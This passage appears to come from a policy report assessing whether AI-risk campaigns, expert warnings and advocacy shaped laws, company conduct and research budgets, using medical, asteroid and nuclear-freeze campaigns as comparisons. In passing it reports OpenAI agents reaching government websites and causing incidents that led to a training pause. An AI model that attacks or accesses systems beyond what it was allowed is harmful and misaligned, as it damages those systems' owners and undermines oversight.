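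Both accounts may be sincere. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so they could have thought they were following the rules while managers thought they were not. OpenAI also has good reasons to protect its designs, which could help a competitor or an attacker. Outsiders cannot judge whether it applied its rules fairly without seeing the evidence. OpenAI had previously dismissed two other safety researchers for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Those dismissals are consistent with both strict enforcement and a habit of removing critics.

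The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to outside experts even if OpenAI was right, because colleagues don't know what they are allowed to share. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. Constantin reports that their letter also cites a *New York Times* account of two employees who told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI paused training only in September, after its agents had reached government websites and the subject had become a public controversy. Private warnings by people with direct knowledge seem to have had less effect than the incidents.

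### Official advisers

Governments also ask scientists for advice. They commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Britain's AI summit in 2023, and its first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The Paris declaration contained little about catastrophic risks, and the United States and Britain did not sign it. It is hard to find a decision that the report clearly changed, though it may have influenced officials less visibly, for example by giving those who draft rules an agreed summary of the evidence.

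The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members are to summarise the evidence on AI every year without prescribing policy. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, voted against their appointment in February 2026, which suggests that it gives the panel little weight. There is no clear evidence yet that the panel has changed a law or a budget.

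California has a better example in the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended that the state require more transparency, collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers. Senator Scott Wiener then added provisions on transparency and incident reporting to SB 53. This order of events suggests that the experts affected the content of the law. But Newsom had already rejected a stricter bill and chosen the experts himself, so they may mainly have given him and Wiener a respectable way to compromise.

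A government can overrule its own scientific advisers even when they are unanimous. In October 1949 the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, led by Oppenheimer, opposed an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. But the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and other scientists were pressing for the new weapon. Three months later, Truman ordered work on it to continue.

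### Trust in scientists who advocate

Scientists may avoid campaigning because they fear losing the public's trust. Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, tested whether this fear is justified in an experiment with 1,235 Americans. Each participant read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, which ranged from a report of data to a call for a specific policy. Participants found him about equally credible in five of them, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, and less credible only when he called for more nuclear power stations. None of the statements changed trust in climate scientists as a group.

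People therefore seemed to object to a particular policy, not to advocacy itself. But a single short statement is a weak test, and many participants may already have assumed that climate scientists want action.

Newer experiments have found larger losses of credibility when scientists take sides in party politics. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told some Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal less and were much less likely to ask for its articles on vaccines. Biden supporters' trust barely changed. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, in *Politicized Scientists*, asked Americans to rate invented profiles of academics. Respondents found politically neutral academics the most credible, and stronger political posts reduced credibility further,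 especially among respondents with opposing politics.

None of these experiments was about AI. A researcher who calls for safety tests is probably closer to the climate scientist who wanted carbon limits, because most voters in both parties want more regulation of AI. That could change if the parties divide over regulation. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Trump blamed his left-wing opponents for rising concern about AI risk. If his supporters come to see safety research as a Democratic cause, researchers who advocate it may lose the trust of the people they most need to persuade.

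### Warnings from people who build AI

Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who sell it. Critics suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful, or to get rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The companies can reply that slowing down costs them money. OpenAI's pause in training and its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra were expensive, at least for a while, which makes marketing alone a less convincing explanation for its warnings. But a company loses much less by slowing down if its rivals do too.

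A warning is informative only if the person would have been less likely to give it had there been no danger. In terms of probability,

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning if dangerous) / P(warning if safe)

Suppose a listener thinks a new system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. The figures here are invented.

| | Company that benefits from warning | Employee who gives up $2 million to warn |
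|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the system is dangerous | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of a warning if it is safe | 60% | 2% |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 10 |
| Listener's estimate after the warning | 27% | 71% |

The company's warning is weak evidence because the company would probably have issued it whether or not the danger was real. The employee's warning is much stronger evidence, but only if the employee is in a position to know. Giving up money shows that people are sincere, but they can still be wrong. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had helped to train models there and at OpenAI, so he knew how the companies worked. He had no comparable experience of the superintelligence he warned about.

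The same test applies to experts who offer reassurance. When Yann LeCun argued at the Munk debate that AI was not an existential threat, he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was also developing AI. Dismissing everyone with an interest would exclude most of the people who have worked on the largest models. Outside evaluators with access to those models can check some of what companies say, which is one reason the dispute over OpenAI's contacts with METR matters.

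Safety researchers outside the companies have interests too. An organisation that studies AI safety will nearly always say that the field needs more money, so a donor learns little from hearing it. The donor would learn more if the organisation said its own next $5 million would do more good elsewhere.

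## What awareness campaigns did to research funding in other fields

There have been large public campaigns about medical research, asteroid detection and nuclear weapons, and the government publishes what it spends on each. Patient groups have the strongest record of raising research budgets, although some of the money would probably have come anyway. Spending on asteroid detection grew most when it suited NASA's other plans. The campaign against nuclear weapons had by far the most public support, but the military budget kept growing.

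### Patient groups and medical research

The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best compared US government research spending on 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007 with each disease's death toll, the tax records of its charities and the congressional hearings at which its advocates testified (Thomas 2012, *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*). The number of large disease charities grew from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003. Diseases with strong organisations received millions of dollars more than the others.

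*The Disease Lobbies* (The Dish, 2013) quotes an article by the science journalist Virginia Hughes, which reports that each extra $1,000 spent on lobbying for a disease was associated, on average, with $25,000 more in research funding for it the following year. Hughes warns that cause and effect are impossible to separate. A charity may lobby hardest when a scientific advance has already made a funding increase likely. Even if lobbying caused the whole increase, the next $1,000 could bring in much less than the $25,000 average.

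Advocates also changed how officials judged research spending. In 1984 the breast cancer campaigner Rose Kushner complained that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was spending about $11,000 per AIDS patient and $400 per breast cancer patient, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012). AIDS activists later won more research money for their disease than any other disease received, and other groups protested that they got fewer "dollars per death". Politicians then pressed NIH to match its spending on each disease more closely to the number of deaths, although its officials preferred scientific criteria. Best found that funding did become more closely linked to deaths.

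The new standard did not help every deadly disease. Funding for lung and liver cancer grew much less than their death tolls would predict, probably because people blame patients for smoking or drinking. Best told Thomas that pancreatic cancer is disadvantaged for a different reason, which is that many patients die before they can campaign.

Best's doctoral thesis, *Illnesses as Interests*, found that these gains spilled over to other diseases, and Best (2019), in *Common Enemies*, argues that NIH would have had a smaller budget without these campaigns. The Los Angeles Times, however, in reporting on Best's work, described the competition between diseases as mostly zero-sum. A disease's share can fall while its funding grows. For example, if two diseases get $100 million each, and after a campaign one gets $200 million and the other $120 million, the second has gained $20 million but its share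 has fallen from 50% to 37.5%.

Congress was rapidly expanding NIH's budget for much of this period, so it could reward one group without taking money from another. When budgets are flat, the competition may be much harsher.

Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat found a smaller role for lobbying in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, a study of rare diseases. Lobbying was associated with "soft earmarks", passages in the reports accompanying spending bills that urge NIH to study a disease but do not require it to. NIH seemed to respond through calls for research on particular subjects, which account for less than a third of its grants. According to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*, the study covered 955 diseases from 1998 to 2008 and put the overall effect at 3% to 15% of new spending on rare diseases. Lobbying was more likely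 to be associated with a change in funding where the science was promising, so some lobbyists may have been giving officials useful information.

### Funding compared with the burden of disease

Researchers often measure a disease's burden in disability-adjusted life-years, which are the years people lose by dying early plus the years they live in poor health, weighted by severity. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) compared this burden with NIH funding for 46 diseases. Burden in 2019 explained 29% of the variation in that year's funding, while funding in 2008 explained 88%. Diseases whose burden had grown the most did not reliably get larger funding increases.

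Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, found a much weaker link. Across 26 diseases, no measure of burden explained more than about 5% of the variation in 2019 funding. The methods probably account for much of the difference, since Ballreich and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very large programmes. Carter and Gevorkian also found that the link had stayed weak or weakened since the 1990s. Best found a stronger link with deaths, but studied more diseases and an earlier period.

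The marginal value of research depends on whether scientists have promising ideas as well as on disease burden, so burden alone doesn't support Carter and Gevorkian's claim that the mismatch is inefficient. In 2019 HIV/AIDS caused 0.4% of the US burden and received 7.7% of NIH's money, while chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) caused 4.5% and received 0.3%. The burden of HIV is low partly because earlier research produced effective drugs, and HIV research also helps patients abroad. But it is harder to think of a scientific reason for a gap this large.

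Funding patterns change little, which is probably the most important result for campaigners. A disease that wins a large budget tends to keep it, so one successful campaign can secure decades of research funding. A disease new to funding has to compete with programmes that already have laboratories, staff and supporters.

### The Ice Bucket Challenge

In the summer of 2014, people filmed themselves pouring ice water over their heads, then challenged friends to do the same or donate to research on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that gradually paralyses people. More than 17 million people posted videos on Facebook, and the campaign raised over $200 million worldwide, according to an ALS Association account published by Giving Compass. The association received $115 million, many times its annual budget.

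The ALS Association's *New report shows significant increases in ALS research spending* (2019) summarises an evaluation by RTI International. Donations from the challenge let the association increase its annual research funding by 187%, and its grantees found five genes connected to ALS. This is good evidence that the challenge paid for research, since the association had far less money before.

The evidence that the challenge also increased government funding is weaker. The association reports that NIH had invested $415.9 million since the challenge in researchers the association funded. However, NIH classified only about $310 million of its spending as ALS research in fiscal years 2014 to 2018, so the larger figure must include work on other diseases or spending in later years. Some of these researchers would have won NIH grants even without the association's help.

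A better test is whether government funding for ALS grew faster than funding for similar diseases. The table uses NIH's *Estimates of Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2018). Fiscal year 2014 ended in September 2014, so NIH had committed nearly all of that year's money before the challenge.

| Disease | 2014 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | $48 million | $78 million | +63% |
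| Parkinson's disease | $139 million | $168 million | +21% |
| Multiple sclerosis | $102 million | $111 million | +9% |
| Huntington's disease | $50 million | $47 million | −6% |
| Frontotemporal dementia | $37 million | $91 million | +146% |
| Alzheimer's disease | $562 million | $1,361 million | +142% |

If ALS funding had grown only as fast as funding for Parkinson's, it would have reached $58 million in 2017. On this comparison, the Ice Bucket Challenge could have brought in an extra $20 million a year. But Congress was also putting a lot of money into dementia research. ALS and frontotemporal dementia share some genetic causes, and NIH counts a project under every disease it concerns, so some of the extra ALS money may have been meant for dementia research.

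Later growth in ALS funding has a clearer cause. In December 2021 Congress passed the ACT for ALS Act, which created programmes for research and for access to experimental drugs. GAO's *Rare Diseases* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the government awarded $276 million under the act from 2022 to 2025. ALS funding rose from $107 million in 2020 to $234 million in 2024, according to *Focus on Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, a page from NINDS, the NIH institute for neurological diseases. Later figures are not fully comparable because NIH changed how it counts spending in 2025 (NIH, 2026). The act's two largest programmes grew by about $51 million in 2023, while NIH's total for ALS grew by $68 million.

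The challenge may have helped the act to pass by making ALS familiar to legislators, but the act came seven years after the challenge, and patients had organised in the meantime. One of their groups, I AM ALS, now has a target of $1 billion. ALS News Today's *ALS research wins big bucks with $313M in new US government funding* reports that the group takes credit for securing $313 million from the 2026 federal budget, though it has an obvious interest in doing so.

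### Whether the giving lasted

Most of the enthusiasm was brief. When the ALS Association repeated the challenge in August 2015, it received $500,000, less than 1% of the previous year's total, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In a Second Go-Around, Response to 'Ice-Bucket Challenge' Is Muted* (2015). Annual donations stayed about 25% above their level before the 2014 challenge, according to the same publication's *Ice-Bucket Challenge No 'Fad' but a Lasting Success* (2016), but that was not enough to sustain the new programmes. The ALS Association later acknowledged that it was spending far more than it was taking in, which it could do only while the 2014 money lasted.

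In *Social Media Charity Campaigns and Pro-social Behaviour* (2023), Fazio, Reggiani and Scervini followed the same British people over several years to study the effect of the Ice Bucket Challenge. Exposure to the challenge made them more likely to donate and volunteer, but mostly for less than a year. Reggiani told Cardiff University that small donors who started giving because of the challenge were an exception and kept giving regularly.

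Critics also worried that the challenge took money from other charities, but research on other large appeals is somewhat reassuring. *Lift and Shift* found that major fundraising appeals increased total donations and changed when people gave to other charities. Civil Society's *Large fundraising appeals do not 'cannibalise' other donations, according to new study* reports that, among British donors with special accounts for charitable giving, other donations did not fall below normal during disaster appeals and telethons. These donors were probably more committed than most people. Gee and Meer, who reviewed the wider research, call the evidence on whether people have a fixed budget for giving "decidedly mixed".

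### Looking for asteroids

Asteroid detection is the closest parallel to research on catastrophic AI risk. A large impact could kill a great many people, none has happened in recorded history, and hardly anyone votes on the issue. Yet in 2018, 62% of Americans told Pew Research Center that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 13% for returning astronauts to the Moon.

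The table gives approximate NASA spending on finding asteroids and, in later years, on defending against them.

| Fiscal year | Spending | Events beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | $1–2 million | Scientists' report (1992); a comet hits Jupiter (1994) |
| 1998 | $3 million | A false alarm about an asteroid in March; *Deep Impact* opens in May |
| 2009 | $4 million | Congress orders a larger search (2005) |
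| 2012 | $20 million | President Obama proposes sending astronauts to an asteroid (2010) |
| 2014 | $40 million | An asteroid explodes over Chelyabinsk (February 2013) |
| 2019 | $150 million | NASA starts building a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid |

The 1992 report, which Congress had requested, proposed six telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. NASA did not build them. In 1998 it adopted the less ambitious goal of finding 90% of nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across within a decade. It told Congress about this goal 13 days after the release of *Deep Impact*, a film about a comet hitting the Earth. *Armageddon*, a film about an asteroid heading for the Earth, came out that July.

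The films may have helped, but NASA had other reasons to act. The comet that struck Jupiter in 1994 had shown that large impacts still happen, and the Air Force had a new telescope system that could search much faster. The increase was only a million dollars or two, but that was enough for the largest asteroids, and NASA announced in 2011 that it had found more than 90% of them. A few million dollars a year achieved a lot because nobody else was paying for a systematic search.

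In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but did not fund the extra work. The National Academies concluded in 2010 that NASA could not meet this deadline with about $4 million a year.

The Chelyabinsk asteroid explosion injured about 1,500 people in Russia, and NASA's head, Charles Bolden, was questioned about asteroid threats at a hearing the next month. NASA's asteroid budget doubled for 2014 while the agency's total budget stayed roughly flat, but the asteroid budget had already risen fivefold before the explosion. The 2014 request also included money for a mission to capture an asteroid for astronauts to visit, which engineers were already studying before Chelyabinsk. The explosion probably made the increase easier to defend, but NASA also needed to find a suitable asteroid for the mission.

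NASA abandoned the capture mission in 2017, but spending on planetary defence continued to grow. Most of the increase by 2019 paid for DART, the spacecraft that struck a small asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit. Attention didn't guarantee money for the next project. In December 2021 Netflix released *Don't Look Up*, a very popular film about politicians who ignore an approaching comet. Three months later the White House requested about $40 million for a new asteroid-hunting telescope, instead of the roughly $170 million NASA had planned on, because other missions needed the money. Congress eventually provided $90 million.

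### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea spread through churches, town meetings and local referendums. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York, and that November voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that voted on them. No campaign about AI has come close to this scale.

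The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a nuclear freeze resolution in August 1982, then passed one by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983. The resolution did not bind the president, and the Senate never passed it. Twenty days after its vote, the House released money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, evidently with the support of many members who had also backed the freeze.

US defence spending rose from $134 billion in 1980 to $210 billion in 1983 and $282 billion in 1987. It might have risen faster without the movement. Activists helped persuade Congress in 1985 to limit the number of MX missiles in silos to 50 instead of 100, but some legislators also wanted to save money, and others doubted that the missiles could survive a Soviet attack.

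On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about the effects of a nuclear war on people in Kansas and Missouri. William Adams and colleagues polled people before and after the broadcast and found that opinions hardly changed. Most viewers already thought nuclear war would be terrible, much as most of the Harvard audience already agreed about AI before hearing Soares. President Reagan had seen the film in October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed".

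Historians disagree about what changed Reagan's policy. He took a more conciliatory tone towards the Soviet Union in January 1984 and signed a treaty in 1987 that banned a class of nuclear missiles. Lawrence Wittner gives the worldwide protest movement much of the credit. Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly that the American movement pushed the administration into opening arms talks in 1982. Beth Fischer emphasises Reagan's own fear of accidental war in late 1983, which came partly from the film and a dangerous NATO exercise. Paul Lettow argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for decades. Many others credit the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985.

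Knopf's claim fits the timing best, since the talks began while the movement was growing. The 1987 treaty came years after the movement's peak and needed Soviet agreement. The film might have affected policy through one viewer while barely changing the views of the other 100 million, and a poll would not detect that kind of effect.

The movement may also have influenced private research funding. In 1985 the MacArthur Foundation started a programme on international security worth about $25 million over three years. But the foundation's trustees could have been responding to the arms race itself rather than to the protests.

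### What the successful campaigns shared

Campaigns that were followed by research funding tended to have an organisation ready to receive the money, organised supporters, a request for a particular programme or sum, and an event that drew attention.

| Campaign | Recipient | Organised supporters | Specific request | Triggering event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's research, 2010s | NIH | Many | Yes | None obvious |
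| Ice Bucket Challenge, 2014 | ALS Association | Few at first | Donate | The challenge itself |
| ACT for ALS Act, 2021 | NIH and the drug regulator | Many | Yes | None obvious |
| Asteroid detection, 2012–2014 | NASA | A few scientists | Yes | Chelyabinsk, for the second increase |
| Nuclear freeze | None for research | Millions | No research request | Reagan's arms build-up |

A triggering event seems to be the least necessary. Alzheimer's had no such event, yet its funding rose by more dollars than that of any other disease Ballreich and colleagues examined. Carter and Gevorkian call the increase a deliberate political act, and describe researchers adding references to Alzheimer's to barely related proposals to get the money. Patient groups had also won a law that requires NIH to tell Congress every year how much more it could usefully spend on the disease. Legislators who wanted to help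 therefore had a reliable figure to vote for, which Obernolte lacked when he sought more money for the federal AI centre.

COPD is a test of the list. In 2007 NIH's heart and lung institute launched a national awareness campaign for the disease. In the institute's surveys, the share of adults who had heard of COPD rose from about half in 2004 to about two-thirds in 2008, though drug advertisements may have caused some of the rise. NIH's annual spending on COPD then grew by 16% after inflation between 2008 and 2019, compared with 10% for all 46 diseases in the Ballreich study. The increase for COPD was only $15 million a year. NIH could receive money for COPD research, but the disease had weak patient organisations, no well-known funding request and the stigma of smoking. The result fits the list, though the campaign aimed to get people diagnosed and may have succeeded at that.

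Pancreatic cancer is a harder case because its campaign had nearly everything on the list. *Advocacy's Power and the Disease Olympics* (Hughes, 2013) describes an active patient group, a sympathetic congresswoman, two famous patients and a bill for $888 million over five years. As the bill neared passage in 2012, scientists objected that Congress was undermining NIH's authority to choose the best research. The sponsors removed the money and extended the bill to other hard-to-treat cancers, and the House passed it unanimously.

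NIH's reported funding for pancreatic cancer rose by 41% in 2015. Lung cancer funding rose by 37% in the same year, while the total for all cancers did not change, so NIH had probably reclassified existing grants. Over the next two years, pancreatic cancer funding grew by 14%, only slightly more than the 11% for cancer as a whole. The campaign made a specific request, which failed because the people who would have spent the money opposed it. A campaign for AI safety research would have the same problem if AI researchers thought the money came with too many conditions.

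### Forgotten campaigns

Lists like this one are subject to survivorship bias, because they consist mostly of famous campaigns, and campaigns usually become famous by succeeding. Suppose 100 campaigns ask for research money and ten succeed, nine of which had a named recipient. We can't tell whether having one helped without knowing how many of the 90 failed campaigns also had one, and few people have studied the failures.

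| Failed campaigns with a named recipient | Success rate with a recipient | Success rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| 81 of 90 | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 45 of 90 | 9 of 54 (17%) | 1 of 46 (2%) |

In the first row, having a recipient makes no difference to success, even though nine of the ten successes had one. A historian who studied only the successes could not tell the two rows apart.

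Best's study is more reliable than the individual stories because it includes diseases with little advocacy. But it covers only 53 diseases and leaves out causes that never became a recognised category of research. A fairer test would take a complete list, such as every disease that had an official awareness month in 2010, and follow NIH's spending on each for the next ten years.

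## Awareness campaigns on AI risk and what institutions did next

Campaigners on AI risk have collected well over 100,000 signatures since 2023, and more than a hundred British legislators have publicly backed their demands. It is much harder to show that the campaigns changed a law, a company or a research budget. Britain had announced the taskforce that became its AI safety institute before either of the two famous open letters of 2023 came out. In 2026, companies and governments took their strongest steps after AI agents had attacked real computer systems.

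### The British taskforce and the letters of 2023

The order of events rules out some explanations for Britain's institute.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Outside advisers urge the government to act quickly on AI |
| 13 March 2023 | The government announces a taskforce |
| 22 March | An open letter calls for a pause in training the most powerful AI |
| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce £100 million |
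| 30 May | AI scientists and company leaders sign a one-sentence statement on extinction |
| 7 June | The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announces an AI safety summit |
| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI safety institute |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park and the institute opens |

The government announced the taskforce in a review of foreign and security policy, published on 13 March according to *How Refreshing?*, an assessment by the defence think tank RUSI. The UK government (2023) said in the review that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had shown the potential of foundation models, which are large AI systems usable for many tasks. It wanted Britain to be at the forefront of the technology. The passage is about national capability and does not mention safety.

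The Future of Life Institute, a US campaign group, dated its pause letter nine days later, so the letter can't have prompted the taskforce. Expert advice is a better explanation. *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), by the AI Council, a committee of outside advisers, says the council sent a memo in December 2022 urging rapid action. But the council, too, was asking the government to build national capability rather than to protect the country from AI.

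By April, UK ministers were promising "safe and reliable" AI, along with economic growth and better public services, in the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. They argued that people and businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it. The £100 million was for AI infrastructure and buying AI for public services.

The pause letter, which had been in the news for weeks, may have contributed to this new emphasis. IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* mentions both but does not claim that one led to the other. Ministers linked the emphasis to their white paper on AI regulation, which they had published in late March after months of work.

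The extinction statement came five weeks after the funding, so it could have affected only later decisions. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, had collected signatures for it from leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sunak announced the summit eight days after the statement. However, he had met the same three company heads on 24 May and discussed "existential threats" with them, so they may have influenced him directly.

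The best evidence that the statement mattered is Sunak's speech of 26 October, which quoted it in full and announced the institute. He might have founded the institute anyway, but he evidently thought the statement would help justify it.

The taskforce had also changed by then. In June Sunak had chosen Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to run it. Hogarth had argued in the Financial Times that April for a slower race to "God-like AI". In the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak said "we owe it to our children and our grandchildren" to make sure AI develops safely. Hogarth's team began testing models for dangerous abilities, and in November it became the institute. Money that ministers had justified mainly as a way to compete in AI therefore went to an organisation that studies its dangers. If the campaigns of 2023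 affected British research funding, they probably did so by helping to change the purpose of money the government had already promised.

### The pause that did not happen

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the pause letter, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. No major laboratory agreed. Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company in July.

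OpenAI's case is less clear. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. But he also criticised the letter, and companies often have gaps between their largest training runs, so a six-month gap at OpenAI would not by itself show that the company was complying with the letter.

The signatories also asked for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". Most later statements on AI risk contain no request for research money. But the signatories didn't name a sum or a recipient, so legislators had no specific proposal to vote on.

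Companies made some promises after 2023, mostly to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for instance, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Protest groups have since tried to enforce such promises. PauseAI, which wants an international halt to the most powerful systems, accused Google of breaking its promise when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a full safety report. The group protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, and 60 British parliamentarians signed its open letter in August. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

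In September 2025 a few protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but neither company stopped developing more powerful models. Protest groups can plausibly claim to have attracted attention, and PauseAI to have recruited politicians, but there is little sign that the companies met their demands.

### Larger coalitions since 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. More than 100,000 people signed it.

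Campaigners then recruited people with other reasons to dislike AI. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include trade unions, religious organisations and family groups as well as PauseAI. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, presents them as a coalition of conservatives and progressives. Popular video makers also have a pledge, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, which calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The video makers claim more than 300 million combined subscribers, though many people must subscribe to several of their channels. Organisers use Americans' postal codes to send each signature to the signer's member of Congress.

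By September 2026, "millions" had backed a demand for human control of AI, according to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026). Signing takes a minute, and people can sign several petitions, so totals like this are better evidence of how far a campaign has spread than of how much its supporters would give up for it.

### ControlAI and British legislators

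ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, briefs legislators on the risk of extinction and asks them to sign its *Campaign Statement*. The statement describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. More than 100 had signed by December 2025, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*.

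*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the fullest assessment of this work. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. They report that 125 legislators had signed by May 2026, after 16 months of work by about three staff who started with no contacts in Parliament. About half of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI signed.

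In a comparison with eight other British campaigns, ControlAI was rated among the fastest and most efficient. But 32 of the 125 legislators who support its campaign sit in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament. The table uses figures from that comparison to show support at Westminster alone.

| Campaign | Westminster supporters | Duration | Supporters per year | Supporters per year for each parliamentary staff member |
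|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 | 16 months | 70 | 23 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |

On these figures, ControlAI was fast, but the People's Pledge was faster and Zero Hour may have been more efficient. However, ControlAI had a harder subject. When ControlAI began, few legislators anywhere had endorsed a warning about human extinction from AI, whereas 61% of the British public wanted an EU referendum before the People's Pledge started.

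ControlAI's supporters have proposed laws, but none has passed. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government refused. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills introduced by individual MPs rather than the government very rarely become law.

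Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called on 14 September for new legislation and a single AI regulator. Because the same committed MP was involved in the amendment, the bill and the committee's report, they are not three independent signs that support was growing. The committee's concerns were also broader than extinction. For example, it wanted people to know when AI plays a part in decisions about them.

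About 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons, supported ControlAI in May. By comparison, 412 MPs, or 64%, backed Friends of the Earth's call for a climate law before Parliament passed one in 2008. A campaign with fewer supporters can win a law if the government agrees with it, but ControlAI had neither a majority of MPs nor the government's agreement.

### Five kinds of result

Campaigners sometimes present signatures, pledges and laws as stages of the same success. The table separates them and gives a prominent example of each.

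| Result | Example | Link to campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | More than 100,000 for a ban on superintelligence | Direct |
| Politicians' pledges | 125 legislators signed ControlAI's statement | Direct |
| Binding rules | California's SB 53 | Likely, but the companies and an expert group also shaped it |
| Company behaviour | OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September 2026 | Uncertain, because its own agents had caused several incidents |
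| Research money | Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 | Close |

In California, groups outside the legislature can sponsor a bill, meaning they help write it and lobby for it. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Encode, a youth-led campaign group, co-sponsored that bill and SB 53. This connects campaigners to a binding rule much more closely than anything in Britain so far.

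The clearest link between an awareness campaign and research funding dates from January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI safety and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Within days Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, gave the institute $10 million. That July it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. The letter probably didn't persuade Musk by itself, because he already advised the institute and had warned publicly about AI the year before. But the organisers had gathered researchers who could use the money and had a way to distribute it.

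### What changed in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The same day, Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

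Campaigners had been asking for something similar for years. Like the superintelligence statement, the OpenAI proposal would make further progress depend on evidence of safety. The statement's signatories also required public support and wanted a ban, while OpenAI suggested an agreement among companies. Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek international rules, as the 70 MPs and peers had asked in September.

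However, the resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because a prime minister who wanted an international agreement would probably have used the G20 anyway. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives other reasons for Burnham's decision. The AI Security Institute had briefed him on the growing risks, he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he thought AI had probably enabled a recent attack on the government department that pays benefits. The statement doesn't mention any campaign. ControlAI says it has briefed the prime minister's office, but that doesn't show that anyone there changed their mind.

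At least four other causes could explain why companies and governments moved when they did.

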